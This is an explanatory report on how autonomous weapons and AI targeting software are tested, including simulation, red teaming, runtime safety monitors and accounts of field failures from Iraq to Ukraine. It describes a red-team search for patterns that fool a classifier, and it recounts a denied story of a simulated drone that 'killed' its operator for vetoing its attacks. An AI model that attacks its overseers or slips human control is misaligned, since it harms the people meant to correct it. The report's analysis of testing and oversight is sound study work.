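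But a failure may occur only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, snow and a white truck. There are 15,000 such combinations and each run includes 120 of them, so 50 runs can include at most 6,000, or 40%. The plan also misses failures that happen only some of the time and failures caused by factors the planners left out.

The Department of Defense uses "coverage" to mean the range of conditions in which testers understand how a system behaves. It distinguishes this from "code coverage", the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run. Testers learn little about a learned classifier from code coverage, because processing a single picture can run nearly all of the instructions.

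A program can also search automatically for the conditions where performance starts to fail. It runs some simulated cases, finds where a small change in conditions causes a large change in results, and runs more cases there. Suppose the classifier works when the sun is high and fails when the sun is low. Checking every half degree between the horizon and overhead would take about 180 runs. A program that repeatedly halves the interval containing the change would find the angle where the classifier starts to fail in about eight runs, and testers could then plan live flights around that angle.

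With many factors, the edge becomes a complicated surface, and the search can miss a small region of failure surrounded by good results. The search also finds the edges of the simulated munition, which match those of the real one only if the simulation is accurate.

### Simulation and its errors

A simulation of the munition includes models of the aircraft, its camera and the world below. The Department of Defense recommends running the weapon's actual software in the simulation where possible, because an imitation could behave differently. Testers can have a program vary the lighting, weather, terrain and sensor noise, which produces far more scenarios than people could write. Engineers call this domain randomisation. People still set the limits of the variation, so if they leave out thick smoke, the simulation will not show how the weapon behaves in it.

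Simulations can run faster than real time, which lets a team complete many runs. But some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so testers also run the software in real time on the type of processor the weapon will carry, to check that it makes decisions quickly enough.

To validate the simulation, the team compares its predictions with measurements from physical tests. It might fly the real munition in 30 sets of conditions, simulate the same 30, and look for patterns in the differences. The guidebook advises testers to compare the spread of the results as well as the average, because a simulation can match the average and still underestimate how often the munition fails. Suppose that the real and simulated munitions both recognise a radar vehicle at an average distance of 2 kilometres, and need at least 1.5 kilometres to line up a dive, but that the standard deviation (a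 measure of spread) of the recognition distance is 100 metres in the simulation and 500 metres in reality. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the simulation predicts that the munition will recognise its target too late about once in 3.5 million flights, when the real figure is about 16% of flights.

A team may miss an error in its simulation if it uses the simulation to choose which live trials to run. If the simulated smoke is too thin, for example, the munition may pass every simulated flight through smoke. A team that follows the advice to focus live trials on uncertain cases will then run none in smoke, and will never collect the measurements that would expose the error. One partial remedy is to run some live trials in conditions chosen at random, whatever the simulation predicts.

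*A New Take on Modeling Simulation for Improved Autonomy*, from the Pentagon information centre DSIAC, explains that developers often train autonomous software in simulation too, because real-world training is expensive. Software trained this way can come to depend on quirks of the simulator. If testers use the same simulator, that dependence will raise the software's test score.

*Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) summarises 22 practices for testing military AI that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts drew up in nearly two years of unofficial talks. One is that a test plan should specify how much testers will rely on simulations and how they will validate the simulations, especially if they expect an enemy to jam or deceive the weapon.

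### Testers who play the enemy

In adversarial testing, a "red team" tries to make the weapon fail. Its members might paint vehicles, build decoys, jam signals or attack the software. They can also use a program to search for weaknesses in simulation. For instance, the program might change a truck's appearance in small steps, keeping each change that raises the classifier's confidence score for "radar vehicle". The Department of Defense recommends repeating these tests with new kinds of attack as the team learns more about the system.

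If a sheet of patterned cloth makes the munition dive on a truck, the testers have found a real weakness. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the munition is reliable, because the red team may have lacked time or knowledge of the enemy's equipment. Giving the team full access to the software lets it mount harder attacks than most enemies could at first.

Testers can also check how the weapon handles accidental faults. They might freeze the camera image or make the reported position jump by 50 kilometres. The weapon should detect the fault and break off its attack. Testers can repeat each of these tests after every software change, but they cannot list every possible sequence of faults.

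### Proofs and hazard analysis

Formal verification checks software by mathematical proof rather than trials. Engineers state a property exactly, such as "the fuse never arms outside the authorised area", and build a mathematical model of the software. A program called a model checker then examines every state the model can reach. If the property holds in all of them, it holds even in cases no tester thought of.

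The proof depends on the assumptions in the model. If a jammer shifts the munition's satellite position reading by 5 kilometres, the munition can strike outside the area even though its software obeys the rule about the fuse. Formal verification also becomes difficult for large systems and is poorly suited to some interactions with the physical world. For the truck, engineers cannot even state the property they need, because nobody has an exact definition of a radar vehicle in terms of pixels.

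Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, to look for accidents that can happen even if every part works as designed. They list the losses they want to prevent and draw the commands and feedback that pass between people and machines. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were not given, given when it was unsafe, given at the wrong time, or continued for too long or too short a time. They then work out how each of these could happen. For example, the munition might dive after its 30 minutes are up because its clock doesn't match the launching unit's.

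The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had gone through the compulsory airworthiness and safety processes, a team of experts analyzed it using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for identifying hazards. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for passing control between person and machine, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures before flying.

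That is strong evidence that the ordinary reviews missed something. It does not show that STPA finds most of the problems, since a different team might have produced a different list. According to the guidebook, results vary widely with the analysts' expertise. The method also does not itself produce probabilities.

### From mixed trials to live ones

A test range cannot easily supply working enemy radars, their crews and heavy civilian traffic. In live, virtual and constructive testing, testers use some real equipment and simulate the rest. Virtual elements are simulated machines that real people operate, while in constructive elements the people are simulated too. Testers start with mostly constructive elements and add real ones as the weapon matures.

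DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme called CODE, which developed drones that work together to attack mobile targets despite jamming, with limited human supervision. Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim describe how its engineers designed a network to feed simulated elements into flights on a live range, so that the drones would have something to respond to.

A mixed trial shows how a real munition manoeuvres in response to a simulated threat, but may show little about whether it would have recognised that threat. If the test computer sends the munition a message that a radar vehicle is ahead, the trial does not test the camera or classifier. If the computer instead draws the vehicle into the camera picture, the result depends on how well the vehicle is drawn.

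Weapons that destroy themselves are expensive to test repeatedly, so testers can put the weapon's camera and software on a reusable drone and record what the weapon would have attacked. The Department of Defense suggests starting with simulation, then using small, cheap aircraft, and then more capable ones. A slow drone does not shake or dive like the weapon, so testers would still need some flights with the real one. In live developmental trials, these flights take place on a closed range, where testers control what the weapon encounters.

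Testers also need to know why the software acted as it did. The guidebook's term for recording this is "cognitive instrumentation". It covers the sensor readings, the software's internal representation of its surroundings and the steps that led to a decision. If the munition selects a truck by mistake, the log can show whether the camera was out of focus, the classifier gave the truck a high score, or later software misread a low score. Engineers would repair each fault differently. Recording can also show that a munition found the right vehicle for the wrong reason, such as the concrete underneath it. But recording the classifier's score does not necessarily explain it, so testers may need other tools.

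### A simpler program that can take over

Runtime assurance adds a simpler program that monitors the autonomous software and takes over when that software is about to break a safety limit. The simpler program follows fixed rules, so engineers can check it more thoroughly than they can check learned software. If a weapon carried a validated program of this kind, the Department of Defense would accept weaker evidence about its autonomous software.

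A monitoring program on the munition could enforce the boundary of the search area, the time limit and a minimum height. It would have to act before the munition reaches a limit. For example, a munition that is flying straight at the boundary and needs 200 metres to turn must start turning at least 200 metres away, and earlier with a tailwind. But if the program intervenes too early, it spoils useful flights. The guidebook describes defining such limits for many quantities at once, and checking them in flight, as a significant challenge.

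This program would not have prevented the strike on the truck. It would have needed a second recognition system to identify the vehicle as a truck, and that system would have had errors of its own. Requiring a radar signal before each attack would have spared the truck, but it would give up the camera's advantage against radars that are not transmitting.

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance to test learned software on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. Engineers first showed that this system worked in the late 1990s and left its core unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022.

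DARPA's dogfighting software easily beat a human pilot in simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that software from four developers then flew on the X-62A in 17 hours of tests in early December 2022. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board, according to GPS Daily's *ACE programs AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*. DARPA's programme manager said the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulation, ADBR reported.

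Less than a year after first installing such software, the team moved on to dogfights against crewed F-16s. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The dogfights started with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

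The team changed nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight, which was reasonable only because the safety trips and the pilot also protected the aircraft. Edwards presents the flights as proof that non-deterministic artificial intelligence can be safe in aerospace. The flights show that a team can develop learned software quickly in a real aircraft under strict limits, but they provide much less evidence about how often the software fails. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly with one unchanged version, they would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 13% per flight.

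The safety trips also protected the aircraft and had nothing to do with choosing a lawful target. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes newer work that comes closer to that problem, testing missile-evasion software, again with pilots who can disengage it. The aircraft is due to get a radar that would let testers see whether the software can distinguish potential threats and how it responds with simulated missiles. DARPA aims to develop software for uncrewed aircraft, which will have no safety pilot on board.

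### What self-driving cars revealed on the road

Armed forces publish little about how their systems fail, but self-driving car companies in the United States have to report crashes. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, uses those reports to argue for physical test ranges. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, sorts crashes in California in 2023 into four categories:

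| Type of crash | Share of crashes | Did designers expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection, where the car brakes for something that is not there and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% | No |
| Poor response to an unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection, such as driving into a pole or gate | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake, where the car senses its surroundings correctly but chooses a bad path | 7% | Yes |

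Only 17% of the crashes were of types that designers had expected. The other types appeared after companies put the cars on real roads. Cummings concludes that armed forces that test weapons only in simulation may never discover comparable faults. She calls for countries to invest in physical test ranges, share the cost with companies and agree on specific test protocols.

Her main example is a 2023 accident in San Francisco. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her, and she fell underneath it. Its software failed to register that she was there, and the car drove to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Someone writing test scenarios might include a pedestrian in the road, but would be much less likely to include one trapped under the car.

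The percentages are shares of crashes, so they do not show how often the cars crashed. The false detections are also partly inferred from the number of rear-end collisions, which make up about 30% of crashes by human drivers, so some of the 50% may have had ordinary causes.

The comparison supports physical testing most clearly for faults in sensing. Cummings mentions shadows and low sun as possible causes of false detections, and a range has real shadows and sun. It is less clear that a range would have produced anything like the Cruise accident, which nobody had planned, because testers plan most of what happens there. An army could get closer to unplanned conditions by flying the munition's camera and software, without a warhead, over ordinary traffic and counting the false detections.

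False detections also matter more for the munition, because it attacks whatever it mistakes for a target, whereas a car that wrongly detects an obstacle brakes, which is usually a cautious response.

### Shortages of ranges, data and testers

Armed forces may be unable to do all of this testing. A study by the Pentagon's independent test office found that no national range was ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically, Inside Defense reported. Test teams were using portable kits instead.

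CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), by Josh Wallin, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, so that programmes do not each build their own. These could include models of the terrain and the enemy. Wallin also wants contracts to require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to test, because testers may not otherwise know about those parts. He proposes looser safety rules for some tests to allow more ambitious trials, since an uncrewed aircraft puts fewer lives at risk in a crash than a crewed one. That argument would be weaker if a test involved a live warhead or if people were near the range.

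Other reviews have found gaps in data and staff. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), a study of how the US Air Force tests AI, called for more money to simulate how algorithms behave on new data, better ways to collect those data, and a suitable workforce, Federal News Network reported. The Defense Science Board (2024) recommended modernising test infrastructure and ensuring a trained workforce. The US government has since cut its AI testing staff significantly, according to Cummings.

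Competition may make these shortages worse. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, said at the launch of Wallin's report that pressure to field AI before rivals do could lead officials to neglect testing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Armed forces would then discover on the battlefield that their systems did not work as intended.

### From test results to permission

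By this stage the team has image-test scores, simulation results, proofs and flight logs. It cannot simply add these up, so it organises them into an argument called an assurance case. For the munition, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for daylight attacks on radar vehicles in open desert. Narrower claims, such as "the classifier rarely flags civilian trucks" and "the munition stays inside its search area", support the main one. The team gives evidence for each claim and explains why that evidence is relevant.

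The team also lists "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For example, the classifier may have learned to recognise concrete instead of radar vehicles. The team could check this with test pictures of trucks on concrete and radar vehicles on sand. Writing down the argument and its defeaters helps reviewers find weak steps, but the team may not think of every defeater.

The Department of Defense notes that it is hard to calculate overall confidence in a case that rests on several claims. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true, and the team is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. In practice the claims are rarely independent, because several may rely on the same simulation.

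Officials can also limit permission to what the team has tested. This approach, called task-based certification, resembles the way armed forces qualify people for one type of work at a time. The munition might first qualify for attacks on radar vehicles in empty desert, then in farmland after further trials. Officials can withhold certification for use near towns if the evidence is poor. This works only if commanders respect the limits or the weapon enforces them. Assessors also still need some subjective judgement for complex tasks. CNAS's list of model practices recommends that test plans include a rigorous process for finding and correcting hazards before armed forces use a system in a new setting.

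Operational testing, in which soldiers use the weapon in a realistic exercise, may reveal problems that engineers would not notice on a range, such as a tired crew entering the wrong coordinates or forgetting that friendly radar vehicles are nearby. The exercise can include jamming, decoys and other units, but the organisers may be unable to reproduce some of the enemy's capabilities. Such exercises are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so they cannot show that a particular failure is rare.

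The Department of Defense expects testing to continue after a weapon enters service. Units would record its performance and report problems, while red teams kept attacking the current version. Testers could plot failures over time to see whether the weapon was improving. Most of the statistical models for such plots ignore changes in the environment, so improvement in the desert would not predict how the weapon performs over a forest.

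The hypothetical munition leaves no records of its own, so to monitor it the army would need another aircraft to film the strike or soldiers to inspect the site afterwards. Without either, the army would know how many munitions it had launched but not how many had hit trucks.

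## How have such weapons behaved in field trials and in war?

Armed forces rarely publish the results of their trials. Most of what outsiders know about recent failures comes from journalists who obtained videos or spoke to witnesses. Most reports from combat come from one of the warring sides or from a company that sells the weapon. Such evidence can show that a weapon has a fault, but it is much less useful for estimating how often the weapon fails.

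### Drone boats off California

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off the California coast to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous drone boats. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats.

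A few weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers reached the captain, who declined medical attention.

The evidence that these accidents happened is good. Taiwan News, which carried more of the same investigation, reports that four people described the capsizing. Two sources verified the videos of the collision, and the landscape matched terrain imagery. The evidence about causes is weaker because it comes from a single anonymous person with direct knowledge, who blamed human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

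If that person is right, the fault lay in how the two products worked together. A boat that obeys its steering commands and a program that issues sensible ones can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined, which is why the Department of Defense guidebook recommends that testers add components one at a time. Neither accident involved the choice of a target, only the more basic matter of whether the vehicle goes where its software sends it and stops when it should.

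A larger failure occurred during an exercise in May 2025. More than a dozen drone boats idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The boats were running Lattice, command software made by the defence company Anduril. Sailors warned of a safety breach and a possible threat to life, according to dev.ua.

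Stopping is often the right response to a fault, and the Directive calls for a weapon to break off when it cannot stay within its limits. But a boat that stops in a crowded exercise becomes an obstacle, as the July collision showed. In a war, a dozen boats that stop together may drift within the enemy's reach. Testers who shut down one boat at a time would learn little about either danger.

### Anduril's aircraft and the company's reply

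Anduril also makes the Altius, a drone that soldiers can launch from land, sea or air to watch an area or carry munitions. Two of them crashed during US Air Force tests in November 2025. One nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground and the other went into a spiral, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, another version of a Reuters report. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* adds that a Ghost X, an uncrewed helicopter from the same company, fell out of control during US Army training near Hohenfels, Germany, in January 2025.

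Both types of aircraft had already been used in war. Anduril delivered about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023 under a $40 million contract, according to Defence Industry Europe. Members of Ukraine's security service found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, dev.ua reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. Other Ukrainian personnel complained that the Ghost performed poorly when Russia jammed satellite navigation. The Journal also reported a damaged engine on the Fury, an uncrewed fighter, and a 22-acre fire in Oregon during a test of the Anvil anti-drone system. The mechanical engine fault and the grass fire may matter to a buyer, but they are poor evidence about autonomous behaviour.

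Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior called the incidents Reuters documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. She added that the Altius had logged more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments. DroneXL (2025) points out that she gave no success rate. Anduril then published a blog post acknowledging failures in tests of the Altius, the Ghost and Lattice, and called such failures "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process".

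The 2,000 flight hours would be more informative if the company had said how many aircraft it lost in that time. If the two crashes in November were the only ones, the rate would be one per 1,000 hours, but the Ukrainian accounts describe others. Hours are also an odd measure for a weapon that destroys itself on its target. A commander needs to know how many launches out of 100 hit the intended target, how many crash in a field and how many hit something else. Total flight hours don't show this, and they combine quiet flights over a test range with flights through jamming.

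### Whether a failed test counts against a weapon

*Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) offers a scholarly version of Anduril's defence. It responds to a story about a US Air Force simulation in which an AI drone supposedly "killed" its operator because the operator kept vetoing its attacks. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel who had told the story said it was a thought experiment. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war, asked what would have followed if the story had been true.

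He answers that the testers would have done their job by finding a dangerous behaviour in a simulator. The drone would have failed its review under the Directive, and the designers would have had to fix the fault or give up the project. He thinks that public demands to stop development after every setback would make weapons worse, because engineers under that pressure learn to show fewer errors without becoming more skilful. He applies this to the F-22 fighters whose computers crashed at the international date line. A manufacturer that knew about the fault and feared a scandal could have kept the aircraft away from the line until they had to cross it in a war.

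Wood is right that a failed trial is no reason by itself to abandon a weapon, and a programme that reports no failures should worry an official more than one that reports several. His argument is also relevant to how the Navy set up its test in July, because a trial meant to impress an audience gives everyone involved a reason to avoid conditions in which the boats might fail.

But the failure is useful only if somebody traces the cause, repairs it and repeats the trial to check that the repaired version works. Neither the Navy nor the boat makers have published evidence of any of these steps. Anduril defended learning from failure, which few people dispute.

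Wood also makes an exception for failures that persist in weapons already in use. That exception weakens the argument as a defence of the Altius, because the crashes and misses in Ukraine came after the company had delivered it for use in combat.

### Recognition outside the laboratory

Misidentifications are harder to notice than crashes because they may leave no trace, so someone has to measure them deliberately. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a well-known example, an experimental program for recognising missiles. It had been trained on pictures of a single missile taken at a slanting angle. When it received pictures from another sensor, which looked almost straight down on several missiles, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, though its confidence in its answers was 90%. Recognition software has improved a great deal since, so these figures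 are out of date, but the example is still a clear case of distribution shift.

In April 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, the study found that the distance at which drones can recognise a target automatically has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions.

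A munition flying at 50 metres per second covers 300 metres in 6 seconds, 1 kilometre in 20 seconds and 2 kilometres in 40. The improvement therefore gives the software much more time to take further pictures and revise its identification of the target. The gap between 1 and 2 kilometres also gives a rough idea of how much combat conditions reduce the software's range, since on average it recognises targets at half the distance it can reach in good conditions. In this summary, CSIS does not separate the effects of weather, terrain, camouflage and camera, so a commander could not use the average to predict performance in fog or snow.

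The study also found that when software steers the last stretch of an attack, the share of small attack drones that hit their targets rises from 10–20% to 70–80%. If each drone has an independent chance p of hitting, an army needs 1/p drones on average for one hit, which is between 5 and 10 without the software and fewer than 2 with it. This fits the study's finding that one or two drones now often do what used to take eight or nine. The hit rate rises mainly because the drone no longer depends on a steady radio link or a very skilled pilot.

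In these attacks, though, the drones are semi-autonomous. A person has already chosen the target, and the software only has to track it, so the hit rate measures homing. Even a 100% hit rate would not show whether the software would tell a military truck from a farmer's truck if it selected targets without a person.

The same study gives a false alarm rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones by their sound and reports them to Ukrainian commanders. Even this figure is hard to use without knowing what it is a percentage of. Crews can mostly trust the alerts if 1.6% of them are wrong, but if 1.6% of all the loud noises the microphones pick up cause false alerts, those could outnumber the drones on a day when few are flying.

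Makers and users tend to give interviewers round numbers about successes. To measure what the general's program got wrong, testers would have to test one fixed version of a classifier on the same objects in different seasons, over different ground and through different cameras.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Inquiries have explained both failures. The Patriot is an American system with a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar tracks, and launchers for interceptor missiles. In automatic mode, it can fire without anyone's consent while its crew watches, which makes it a human-supervised autonomous weapon. In semi-automatic mode, the crew has to authorise each launch.

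The first was a British Tornado with a crew of two, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radars, based on its flight path and speed. A jet descending towards an airfield behind the battery can look much like a missile diving on the battery's radar. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the classification criteria were too broad, because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles that exist around the world rather than on the threat Iraq posed.

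The computer had therefore applied its criteria as written, so this part of the Patriot could have passed verification. The failure was in validation, because the specification did not suit airspace full of friendly jets.

Other safeguards failed at the same time. An aircraft's identification equipment is supposed to answer a coded radio signal with a coded reply that marks it as friendly. The battery interrogated the Tornado and received no answer. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any such signal during its flight, and suspected a power failure. A second, simpler set of codes might have helped, but the battery had not loaded them. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to the headquarters that could have told them about returning aircraft. (The board called this isolated way of working "autonomous",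 which in this case referred to the battery's separation from headquarters and not to its software.)

The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was coming at them and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they launched. The board found that they were fully trained, but that the training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. It also thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A person authorised the attack, but almost all of that person's information came from the computer.

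Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar, but nobody died. He had received a warning that a radar had locked on to him and mistook it for an enemy radar.

On 2 April a Patriot unit near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's later account, officers who saw the track ordered the launchers made ready but had not decided to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready and the track still counted as a threat, it launched two interceptors without a further order. Scharre suggests that the track may have been false, produced by interference between Patriot radars too close together.

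The two crews therefore went wrong in different ways. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification and fired. The officers near Karbala gave an order they meant only as preparation, and may have misunderstood what the machine would do with it. Requiring a person to approve each launch would not have saved the Tornado, but it might well have saved the F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance and reported in January 2005 that the identification equipment had worked poorly and that the units lacked a shared picture of the aircraft around them. It also criticised how the army operated the weapon, which worked largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but few missiles came. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

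The board's numbers also show that a failure rate depends heavily on what is counted. Patriots successfully engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If those nine and the two friendly aircraft were the only objects they fired on, about 18% of their engagements were mistakes. But the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down only about 1 friendly flight in 20,000. Many of those flights never came near a Patriot, so the rate for exposed aircraft was higher. A manufacturer could truthfully quote either the 18% or the 1 in 20,000, but the first matters to someone deciding whether to trust a launch that has just happened, and the second to a pilot about to take off.

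### Libya in 2020

In March 2021, the United Nations panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya described a possible attack on people by an autonomous weapon with learned recognition, the first such case to be widely reported. It took place during fighting around Tripoli a year earlier, when forces allied with the recognised government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors, hunted down the retreating troops and their convoys. According to the panel, users had programmed these weapons to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

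The passage mentions remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons in the same sentence, and does not identify a particular strike, a victim or any evidence that a Kargu-2 was choosing its own target at the time. A weapon's ability to attack without a data link does not prove that anyone used it that way. Newspapers nevertheless reported this as the first killing by an autonomous robot. The manufacturer's chief executive later denied that this had happened, saying that a Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The company had an interest in denying it, and had itself advertised image processing and machine learning.

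The episode is evidence that a weapon which may have had this ability was in use in Libya. It does not show how the weapon behaved, and nothing published since has settled that question.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, speaking at an event in the Ukrainian embassy in London. The attack he described had happened about two years earlier. According to OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest*, a Polish account of the New Scientist article, a Ukrainian unit launched ten drones towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar as an experiment.

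The quadcopter drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres, which took about 10 minutes, then switched to what the developers called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for people, vehicles and buildings and attacked them. No operator had a link to the drones or could see their video. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that anything in the area would die, and that this was a test nobody had applied more widely.

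The claim that the drones killed soldiers autonomously rests on two inferences. The first is that no person could have picked out the soldiers, because the developer says the drones had no link to an operator. The second is that these drones caused the deaths the unit discovered afterwards, when it sent human-piloted drones to inspect the area and the pilots saw a couple of dead soldiers and a truck. No recording shows the autonomous drones attacking the soldiers or the truck.

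Dead soldiers and a wrecked truck could have many causes in one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front. A survey of the area just before the launch would have helped rule out other causes, but the published accounts do not mention one. Kokhanovskyy was not present, and his company had supplied the technology. The Ukrainian ministries of defence and foreign affairs did not answer questions about the test.

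Even if he is right in every detail, two soldiers and a truck account for perhaps three of the ten drones. The others may have crashed, missed, found nothing, or hit something that the inspecting pilots did not see. Nobody could say whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender when the drones found them. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), relaying an article in Ars Technica, notes that nobody knows how well the drones chose their targets compared with human pilots.

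Other statements conflict over how much autonomy Ukraine's weapons have had. A Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, and people at the London event said that the government forbade the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. The CSIS study found in April that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said in August that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

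These statements may all be true if the test was a single experiment and CSIS was describing weapons in regular service. Fedorov's remark makes it more likely that something like this happened. But he may have been referring to the same test, so these should not be counted as two confirmed cases.

The story also lost details as it spread. Areej's commentary in Homeland Security Newswire dates the report to June 2026 and says that the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers. It omits that the test was two years old, that the report's source was not there and that nobody filmed the attacks.

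### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone attack killed people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), a first report published the same day, gave a toll of two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy among the injured, and did not mention autonomy. The death toll later rose to three: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

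Ukrainian specialists had suspected for some days that Russia was modifying the Molniya, a cheap drone made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam that carries up to 5 kilograms of explosive. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister and an expert on military radio, reported that a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site, according to Glavred's *Поганий знак": "Флеш" попередив про нові модифікації російських дронів*. 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ* reported that he later said Russia was using such drones in large numbers at Zaporizhzhia and warned that drone detectors no longer gave protection. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) dates the first interceptions of AI-equipped Molniyas to late June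 and credits them to interceptor drones made by General Cherry.

On 24 August, a New York Times investigation linked the three deaths to autonomy. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. They had examined the wreckage of the fatal drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city.

| What the investigators reported | What it supports | What it leaves open |
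|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering them by radio | They could have been flying to stored coordinates |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars | The drones could run image recognition | The computer might only have navigated |
| Pictures of the terrain in the computer's memory | The drone compared them with its camera view to stay on course | How it chose what to hit |
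| Code listing the types of object to attack | The designers meant the software to pick the final target | Whether it did so on this flight, and what it picked |

The missing antenna, the focus of most public discussion, is weak evidence that the weapon selected its own targets. Many missiles fly to a programmed point without a radio link and are not usually called autonomous weapons for that reason. The code is far more important evidence, but no outside body has published a check of it. The hardware evidence does not rest entirely on the Ukrainian side, because Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own.

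It is also unclear which findings come from the drone that killed the three people. Officials showed reporters two other wrecks, and Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. Tom's Hardware writes that investigators read modules from this attack and from intact test drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the computers were found in the wreckage of other drones. The claim that the fatal drone flew autonomously is therefore partly inferred from similar aircraft in the same campaign. That inference is reasonable, because the group flew in radio silence and the model was already known, and it is much better founded than the story from Libya.

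According to these accounts, operators sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to find a target there, such as a propane tank. But on the way it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

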